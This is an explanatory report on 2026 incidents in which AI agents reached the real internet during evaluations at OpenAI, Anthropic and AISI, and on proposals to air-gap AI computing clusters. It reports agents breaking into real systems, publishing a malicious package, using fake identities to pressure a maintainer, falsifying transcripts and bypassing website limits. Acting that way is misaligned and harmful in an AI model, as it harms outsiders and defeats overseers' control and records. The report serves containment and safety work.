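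Repairing the mirror's flaws would not have been enough, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents could post on the July message board with only the permissions they needed to install packages. Researchers also warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Some people now propose an air gap around the whole computing cluster. This would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but they could still have exchanged messages and attacked OpenAI's own machines inside the cluster.

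Others put more weight on the models themselves. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while some read the same message board and refused, so access alone cannot explain the difference. OpenAI later tested models on ExploitGym's hardest tasks in a simulated environment with tempting targets nearby. Without the safeguards that customers' versions have, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This suggests training can make a large difference, although Astra may have recognised the test.

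OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) still found that the company's report contained little self-reflection about its decision-making, safety culture or approach to alignment.

Better monitoring might have stopped the attack even with the same sandbox and models. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had let the test continue after the one on 27 June. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises how staff responded.

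Under the new procedure, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that staff could now stop training immediately if a model used the internet improperly, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

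Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. Most of these changes were experiments that were easy to notice. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately use. Both findings could be correct if the monitors use a different record from those transcripts, but an operator should still keep its main logs where agents cannot change them.

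The failure to act on warnings was probably the least disruptive one to avoid. OpenAI had signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Keeping the tests switched off after any of them would have delayed some research but prevented the July intrusion. It would not have changed the models' habit of probing, which could have caused trouble in another environment.

In their independent investigation, Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much each failure contributed. They spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, and did not examine the safeguards or the company's planned remedies. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that, apart from the removals noted in the text, it removed nothing important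 to their conclusions.

According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require running the models in similar situations, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. It would also help to retrain a model without selected parts of its training data and see whether the behaviour disappears, which could show whether impossible tasks in training taught the agents to look for a way out.

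## Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute: tests with and without the internet, 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 led Anthropic to check whether its own agents had reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be offline. A few had, through a connection that was open by mistake. Days later, AISI, the UK government's testing institute, found that Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people during a test, using an internet connection that AISI had deliberately switched on. In October, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but limits what the company can learn about a model before releasing it.

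### A connection that nobody knew was open

Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag cybersecurity tests. In these tests, the agent gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on a practice network to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". An outside company, Irregular, supplied the environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Claude did have access, because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

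Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

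In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident that the first review had missed. It occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because Anthropic also found that a model's reasoning can lead an automated monitor to mistake a real attack for a simulated one.

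Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate at which connected agents misbehave cannot be calculated from these figures, because Anthropic does not specify how many of the runs had a working connection.

### A connection that AISI wanted

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, gives two reasons for allowing internet access. Agents needed to download tools for the task, and AISI wanted to measure what they could do under the same conditions as a capable human attacker, who would be online. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

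The test compared two practice networks, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages to real people, and one agent left public notes that later agents found and used. AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several attempts came close to succeeding and that people's caution, rather than any technical barrier, stopped them.

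Nine runs out of 43 is 21%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not fully so, because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear to have no permitted solution. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted the same way even with the instructions they needed. The 21% figure comes from one difficult task and can't be applied to Mythos 5's work in general.

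No agent in this test tried to break out of its sandbox. An air gap would have protected the maintainer, but AISI would not have chosen one because it wanted the internet connection. An air gap would have been more useful in Irregular's tests, where everyone wanted the agent offline and only a wrong setting connected it.

Of AISI's two reasons for connecting its cyber tests to the internet, the need for tools is the weaker. Staff can stage tools in advance or supply them through a package mirror, but they can't reproduce the whole internet that a human attacker would use. AISI now plans to give its cyber tests the detailed network controls it already used in all its other tests, and will require a reason for granting internet access. It says the open connection was an acceptable risk with earlier models, but concedes that it didn't reconsider this quickly enough as models improved.

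### The October cut-off

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports milder behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-opening tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. Fortune reported in October 2026 that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

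Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The restriction therefore extends well beyond cybersecurity tests, but it does not appear to cover Claude's ordinary use inside the company, where some of the unintended actions took place.

According to the headline of Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the evaluations will stay offline until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. Taken literally, that condition would be very hard to meet, because even if agents did nothing wrong in 10,000 monitored runs, the true rate of harmful actions could plausibly be as high as three in 10,000.

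It is unclear whether Anthropic has restored access. In November it published desktop scores for an "offline set" of tasks, which suggests it had not. But it also published a score for Fable 5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and in September those tools included web search. The company may have run that test before the cut-off, made an exception for search, or restored some access.

| | Irregular's tests | AISI's test | Anthropic's internal evaluations since October |
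|---|---|---|---|
| Live internet | On by mistake | On deliberately | Off when the policy began |
| Known problem | Agents broke into real systems in seven runs | Agents took unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs | Earlier connected agents misused real websites |
| What researchers lose by closing the connection | Very little, because the tests were meant to be offline | Some realism, plus the time needed to stage tools | Realistic tests of web search and computer use |

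### Rules for outside testers

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same rules it follows itself, set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, a cyber test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox connects only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. Testers check this setup before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably notice and stop an agent that goes beyond its task.

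Before the real test, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this closely, with the internet off and ideally with a second sandbox around the first. Anthropic recommends doing this at length because the real test may involve thousands of runs. If an agent would find a particular weakness in one run out of a thousand, a tester who tried 100 runs would miss it about 90% of the time, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

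Testers also have to confirm that each task is solvable. Two of the incidents in Irregular's environment began when Claude had trouble reaching its intended target and looked for another one online. In the January incident, according to Anthropic, the agent broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. An agent also needs a working way to stop, because its target could fail partway through a task that testers had confirmed was solvable.

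Another rule is that the prompt should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still applies if somebody misconfigures the network. The second becomes false, and an agent that reaches a real website may conclude that it is part of the simulation. Testers must also state which targets and actions are allowed, and run a monitor that ends the test if the agent goes beyond them.

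Even a test that follows all these rules is not air-gapped, because the sandbox stays connected to the model service. This connection lets the tester use the newest model without buying hardware to run it, but another configuration mistake could open a route to the internet, which is why the check before every evaluation is so important.

An outside tester could use a real air gap only if Anthropic gave it the model weights. The air gap would protect people outside the test from the agent, but thieves would have another place to steal the weights from. Anthropic already has the weights, so it could air-gap some of its own tests without adding that risk.

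### What an offline test can't measure

Anthropic can still use stored pages, as BrowseComp-Plus does, to test how well an agent searches and reads. But such a test gives little evidence about whether the agent would notice that a live page had just changed, find a source nobody expected, or cope with a site going offline.

Computer use is harder to simulate. An offline desktop is enough for editing a spreadsheet, but to test what happens after an agent submits a web form, staff have to build the system behind the form. The misconduct that Anthropic reported in October involved real forms, fees and access restrictions. Staff can build a practice version of each, but they have to anticipate the need for it, and a mistake in the practice site could make an ordinary task impossible.

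Real people are the hardest part to replace in an offline test. Another AI model could play the software maintainer in a simulation, but it might be more or less suspicious than a person. A tester who needs to know how people would react can recruit volunteers who know they are in an experiment. An offline test loses access to strangers, but testers had no right to experiment on strangers without their consent, so that loss should not count toward the usefulness cost.

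More seriously, offline tests are less likely to expose behaviour nobody has imagined. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not reveal the risk of misconduct this severe. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, though the company has since added one. AISI likewise learned from its open test that an agent would deceive real people without being specifically instructed to. Researchers could recreate these situations offline only because they already knew about them.

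This supports some testing with the internet, but not the kind AISI was running in July. General security monitoring caught the agent there on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. A test with live monitoring and a short list of reachable sites would be somewhat less realistic, but it could still produce surprises with less risk to outsiders.

Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. Suppose that 10% of a developer's tests need live websites and that simulated sites preserve 60% of the value of those tests. Cutting off internet access then loses 4% of the tests' total value. If the simulations preserve only 20%, the loss is 8%. These numbers are invented, and they assume that missing a danger is no worse than an ordinary gap in the results. If one live test would have revealed a fault that later harmed thousands of customers, the real loss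 would be much larger.

### Does an artificial setting change behaviour?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. It may take more risks if it thinks that no real person can get hurt. The 2026 incidents provide evidence for this, since the models often described the real internet as a simulation.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

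By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the task history, were much more likely to judge that the internet was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had pursued the task recklessly.

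When the researchers ran the same kind of experiment on the research model that had stopped its attack, it kept going in most of the repeated runs. Opus 4.7 responded better to another change. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This supports the rule about stating limits in the prompt, at least for Opus 4.7.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

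How much this should reduce the 30% depends partly on how often the model would call a real situation simulated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newer model calls its environment simulated in 90% of the tests and acts harmfully in a third of those, which gives 30%. If it called its environment simulated in only 3% of similar real situations, and again acted harmfully in a third of those, its rate of harmful action there would be 1%. This assumes that the model's statement explains its action. If the statement is an excuse, the rate in real situations could be much higher.

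There is some evidence that a model's claim to be in a simulation can be an excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, but the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. They advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that everything is simulated.

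According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of better training or because they are more aware of being in a test. An offline test can't easily separate these explanations, because both would produce the same good score.

The November results for Claude Mythos 5.2 have this problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour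 in real use harder to predict. In a separate test that AISI described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Some of the improvement is probably real. Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate while voicing less suspicion, so suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 39%. But models can suspect a test without writing it down. Even if the 3.1% is accurate, an agent would give in to about 31 of every 1,000 similar temptations, so a developer would still need a secure sandbox.

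### Paused work and reassigned engineers

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found signs of internet access. By 31 August, its own evaluations and those run by outside testers had resumed under the new rules. Anthropic describes the internal pause as brief. It also paused higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

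The new monitor blocks an action before it runs if the agent appears to be probing or escaping its environment, or has unexpectedly reached the internet. It then ends the task and alerts a person. For training, Anthropic had to modify the monitor so that training would not reward the model for learning to evade it. This makes monitoring harder to add to training than to an ordinary test, and helps explain why some training stayed paused for longer.

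The company also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Fortune (2026) reports that these moves started in April, months before Anthropic discovered the incidents. Some researchers also moved to security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Anthropic says most had done so by early summer.

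If all 150 engineers had spent three months on this work, it would have taken more than 37 engineer-years. Only part of that time would be attributable to isolating agents. The engineers tightened the environments where agents run and set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but they also reduced the number of accounts with access to model weights and replaced old systems. A company worried about ordinary hackers would have reason to do much of this even if its agents always behaved well.

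The spring effort also missed the weakness that caused the incidents. Anthropic concedes that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Most of the monitoring of these evaluations consisted of automated reviews of a sample of transcripts after the tests. Checking a partner's network connection before each test would have taken far less work than reassigning 150 engineers and would probably have prevented all four incidents.

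### Containment and the causes of misconduct

Anthropic argues that containment and monitoring can catch dangerous actions but don't address why a model takes them. This matters because most customers want agents that can use the internet, and a model that behaves well only because its test environment is offline may misbehave once a customer connects it.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the same model before this training and several public Claude models did not behave nearly as badly. This is good evidence that faulty training can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence about what happened to Mythos 5, because Anthropic had filtered many faulty environments out of its normal training. The company could not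 find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

Fixing training is also slow and incomplete. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

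Containment has the advantage of being testable now. A tester can find out in minutes whether a sandbox reaches the internet, but nobody has an equally reliable way to find out why a model acts as it does. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. AISI (2026) similarly holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and that the model's alignment needs separate study.

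The two kinds of work compete in one respect. Researchers studying misconduct need to see it in realistic conditions, which are harder to create without internet access. This gives Anthropic a reason to restore access selectively, starting with tests in which the agent only reads a few approved websites. Tests that let an agent submit forms, create accounts or write to strangers should wait longer, because a mistake there affects people who never agreed to take part.

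## Proposals to isolate the computing clusters of AI developers

Anthropic's October 2026 restriction on internet access covered only its internal evaluations. Some security researchers want developers to prepare to air-gap the entire computing clusters where they train models and where their agents do research. The main aim is to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, but an air gap would also keep agents off the internet.

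### RAND's five security levels

The best-known source for the idea is *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American research institute. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, summarises the resources that RAND assumes each attacker has:

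| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees | Up to $1 million and several months |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | Up to $10 million and a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion and several years |

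At SL3, researchers can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, through a connection that limits how much data comes out, or in a secured room with no outside connection. At SL4, the weights stay on physically separate machines with a few managed connections, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, training and any research that needs direct access to the weights move to a completely isolated network. Several people must approve anything that leaves, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month, whether over cables, on drives or in documents. Staff may not connect an outside device even to fix a critical fault.

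RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. According to SecurityWeek, the necessary measures could take five years to put in place.

Developers were far from this in 2025. In *Security*, a talk from May of that year, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 at the end of 2024 and thought Google might have reached SL3. These estimates are informal, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened their security.

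RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, an air gap would make a developer's AI much less useful without protecting its weights from those states, although it could still help contain agents.

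### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that Thiergart co-leads, is trying to work out how a developer could build to RAND's highest security level, SL5. It started in March 2025 and now has about 100 technical participants, including security engineers from leading AI companies. It wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

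*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft standard, lists OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security among its contributors, though this doesn't mean either company endorses it. The draft is mainly for developers close to automating their own AI research, and it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips.

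The design has two layers. The outer layer is an air-gapped network for developing, training and using models. It can join several sites by encrypted lines, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. Inside it are "weight enclaves", groups of machines that hold the weights of the most sensitive models. Only tested and approved code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. (The draft calls the enclaves air-gapped too, but a connection of limited capacity joins them to the outer network, so strictly speaking they are not.)

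A research agent would span the two layers, both of which are behind the air gap. Its model would run in an enclave, and the experiments it designed would run in restricted environments on the outer network. The agent could try out new code without waiting for a person to review it in full, so it would keep much of its usefulness for programming and running experiments.

Papers, data and software would enter through a physically separate staging area. Automated tools would check them for malicious content, including text meant to manipulate a model, and people would review some or all of what the tools flagged. A one-way link called a data diode could then carry the approved material into the cluster. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available tools can't reliably detect malicious content from a sophisticated attacker. The diode would stop a manipulated agent from sending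 secrets back over that link, but the agent could still sabotage research inside the cluster.

The draft also doesn't settle how to train one model across several sites. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and staff must hand-carry encrypted drives for any transfer that exceeds the outgoing limit. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of exchanging training updates by drive once a day. A company that had designed its training around fast links between data centres might have to redesign it or abandon the plan. Thieves could also target the drives, so the encryption keys would need separate protection.

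### Weights that serve customers

Isolation conflicts most directly with selling access to a model, because a customer's question has to reach a machine that holds the weights and the answer has to come back. RAND therefore exempts the copies of the model that serve customers from the isolated network. At SL5, these copies would run on sealed hardware that let them answer questions and receive limited further training but never output the weights. RAND knew of no such hardware in 2024.

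A developer that releases a model without a secure way to serve it has to put a copy of the weights on less secure machines, where a thief can steal them. The air gap around the training cluster then protects the developer's unreleased models and research, but not the products it already sells. This protection becomes more valuable if the developer keeps its strongest models for itself. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as AI automates research, more of a model's economic value will come from use inside the company.

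A developer could run two clusters, an isolated one for its strongest unreleased models and a connected one for customers. Research that needed the live web could use a released model on the connected cluster. This would preserve some of the BrowseComp-style work that isolation makes impossible, though with a weaker agent. The developer couldn't use one cluster's idle machines for the other's work, so it would need more chips or have to accept longer queues.

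Some customers could use an isolated service. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites that would run finished models but not train new ones, using data diodes to control traffic. RAND thinks they could be built now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for most other uses. Venado, the supercomputer at Los Alamos, already runs an isolated model for a few weapons laboratories, though it was not designed to meet SL5.

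### Why large files are easier to keep in

A limit on outgoing data works because model weights are much larger than most of a model's useful output. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, a file measured in terabytes is impossible to memorise and harder than an idea to smuggle out unnoticed. A covert signal in a laboratory would take decades or centuries to send such a file, but a network cable could send it in hours. A hardware limit slows the cable even if the attacker controls every computer behind it.

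Let *S* be the size of the weights, *f* the fraction a thief needs, and *L* the amount of data that may leave each month. If the thief uses the whole allowance, the theft takes

*fS* / *L* months

The fraction matters because a thief may not need the original file. Developers often store each weight with 16 bits, but RAND notes that models can still perform well with 4, which makes *f* a quarter. RAND also advises treating the file as at least ten times smaller than it is, since attackers may find other ways to shrink it. With RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes a month, the times are as follows:

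| Size of the weights | Thief needs the full file | Thief needs a quarter | Thief needs a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 20 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 2 terabytes | 40 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 10 terabytes | 17 years | 4 years | 20 months |

By itself, the monthly limit is weak protection for a one-terabyte model. RAND's SL5 also requires several people to review everything that leaves, and it includes the hardware limit from SL4, which RAND suggests setting at about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that allows 50 gigabytes a year over network connections. Thiergart and colleagues give no fixed number and would set the limit according to the model's size and the threat.

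The effect on usefulness depends on what has to cross the boundary. An allowance of 50 gigabytes a month would give 1,000 researchers 50 megabytes each, or about 17,000 pages of plain text, which is more than most people could read in that time. The same allowance would barely cover a large image collection. It would be far too small for a popular chatbot, since sending 10 million customers 5,000 characters each per day would use it up in one day.

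The effect of a limit also depends on where it applies. RAND's monthly limit applies at the edge of the isolated network, so work inside doesn't count against it. The Task Force's limit applies at the edge of each enclave, so an agent would use some of the allowance whenever its model sent code to an experiment on the outer network. Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining results before sending them, leaving out the model's written reasoning, or sending only a plan that a less capable model could carry out. The less capable model may do the work less well, and if the reasoning is left out, any monitor that reads it would have to run inside the enclave.

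RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work. The experts may have been picturing different kinds of work, since a limit that is generous for text can severely hinder work with large datasets.

### Secrets that fit on one page

A limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect research ideas. Dean compares stealing one kilobyte of the most important secrets, an amount an employee could memorise, with stealing two terabytes of weights. Dean calls the difference a factor of about a million, but by those figures it is two billion.

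Such ideas can be very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, estimates that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor that learned two years' worth of improvements could get the same performance with an eighth of the computing.

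Protecting ideas mostly means restricting people. At the highest levels of security, a developer might have to divide research into compartments, so that few employees knew the whole of any project, and limit researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more when protecting ideas than when protecting model weights. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret American programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies.

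An operator of isolated agents can avoid some of this loss of usefulness. Agents inside the cluster could read results from every project without taking them outside, and the operator could limit which results each employee saw. But the agents would then have to explain their work to employees who knew only part of it and would be less likely to notice mistakes or sabotage.

### What researchers would have to give up

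AI researchers depend heavily on other people's code. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the strict software review it proposes for SL4, because each relies on many other components. A developer would have to put great effort into securing these platforms or write its own replacements. Researchers could get new papers through staging, but they might have to wait to try the accompanying code until everything it depended on had been reviewed.

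Safety research is particularly affected because many popular tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, require full access to the weights. RAND notes that these tools would break its rules for ordinary work even at SL3. It proposes that researchers instead work in a secured room, where they can run any code on the weights because nothing can leave. Interpretability work could therefore continue under isolation, but only for people with access to the room. The Task Force's design would slow exploratory work further by banning interactive coding inside enclaves.

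Isolation would also make collaboration harder. The draft standard bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls from its rooms, which would normally have no windows. Anyone without the highest internal clearance would need a constant escort, so even a short visit like the one METR and Redwood Research made to OpenAI would take up cleared staff's time. Outside researchers couldn't examine the most sensitive systems from their own offices.

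Recruitment could be the hardest problem. Thiergart points out that many technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens, that government clearance takes too long for the industry, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. The Task Force therefore allows secure offices in cities and proposes its own vetting system. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting would keep out a foreign government's spies.

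### Money and time

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, thinks full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars, which is the largest published cost estimate. The government would own the facilities and run them with private companies. Presumably much of the money would pay for chips and buildings that a developer would need anyway, so the extra cost of security would be lower, but Nevo gives no separate figure for it. The plan starts with small pilot sites that run models without training them from scratch. In an emergency, these sites could also hold a model that turned out, after training, to be too dangerous to leave on ordinary servers.

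Dean forecast in April 2025 that moving from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months if the government made it a top priority. That is much faster than the five years mentioned above, but the forecast is for a scenario in which a foreign theft has already alarmed the government and AI does much of the security work. The Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 depends on developers starting the slow parts early.

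No one appears to have published an estimate of how much research productivity an AI developer would lose behind an air gap. RAND found that experts differed widely about the costs of the strictest measures. In its draft, the Task Force promises to balance security with speed but does not measure the loss. A developer could run a trial by moving one team and its agents to an isolated cluster for three months and comparing their output with that of a similar team that stayed connected. One trial would be weak evidence because research output varies a great deal, but it would probably show which missing tools caused the longest delays.

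### How much OpenAI already relies on agents

OpenAI has published figures that show how much research work such a trial might affect. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks people gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

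These figures measure reliance on agents, not how much less useful the agents would be if isolated. A developer can run its own models behind an air gap, so its researchers wouldn't lose the agents altogether, whereas a company that rents a model from someone else might. Monitoring a training run, the task with the highest success rate, requires little internet access if the agent is in the same cluster as the run. List prices also exceed what the computing costs OpenAI, and they don't measure the value of the work.

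Still, when researchers use AI heavily, losing even a small share of that use is expensive. If isolation prevented a tenth of the median researcher's use, that researcher would lose $240 worth of AI a day at list prices. Isolation could also slow the remaining use, for example by making agents wait for software packages.

### The case for physical separation

Supporters of an air gap think that logical isolation can't stop the strongest attackers. Dean reports that attendees at AI security workshops strongly agreed in anonymous polls that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. Attendees may worry more about theft than other people do, but their view fits RAND's conclusion that nobody could yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Thieves could also remove a stolen model's safety training, so the harm would extend beyond the developer's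 lost investment.

The agents themselves are another reason to isolate clusters. Under OpenAI's rules, a model's cyber ability is "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the goal. Such a model might also be able to defeat the software that confines it. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. This is evidence against relying on logical defences alone, although the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access.

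Thiergart doesn't think any containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but argues that it could give people time to find better solutions. The Task Force's first draft only partly helps with such containment, because it leaves measures designed specifically for misbehaving AI to later versions. An air gap around the cluster also doesn't protect the machines inside it from the agents.

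### Safety work, rivals and timing

Opponents worry that isolation would slow the research that makes models safe. If interpretability researchers wait weeks for tools while training continues at full speed, the developer may understand its next model less well than its last. This objection is strongest against a badly designed air gap. A developer could reduce these delays by giving safety teams priority in the secured rooms and bringing in their tools first, but it would still lose some outside collaborators.

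A careful developer could also fall behind its rivals. Nevo acknowledges that a company puts itself at a competitive disadvantage if it invests heavily in security when its rivals do not. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a less careful rival, and isolation slows its research by 10%. After a year it has lost 1.2 months of its lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, isolation protects the lead on average only if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points. If isolation slows research by 30%, the cut must exceed 60 points.

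This calculation counts only the race. Including the harm that thieves or escaped agents could do to other people would strengthen the case for isolation, while including the delay to useful products would weaken it. The calculation also treats slower progress as a loss, and not everyone in the industry agrees. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If a rule required every leading developer to isolate its clusters, none would lose ground to the others by complying, though developers in countries without the rule would gain.

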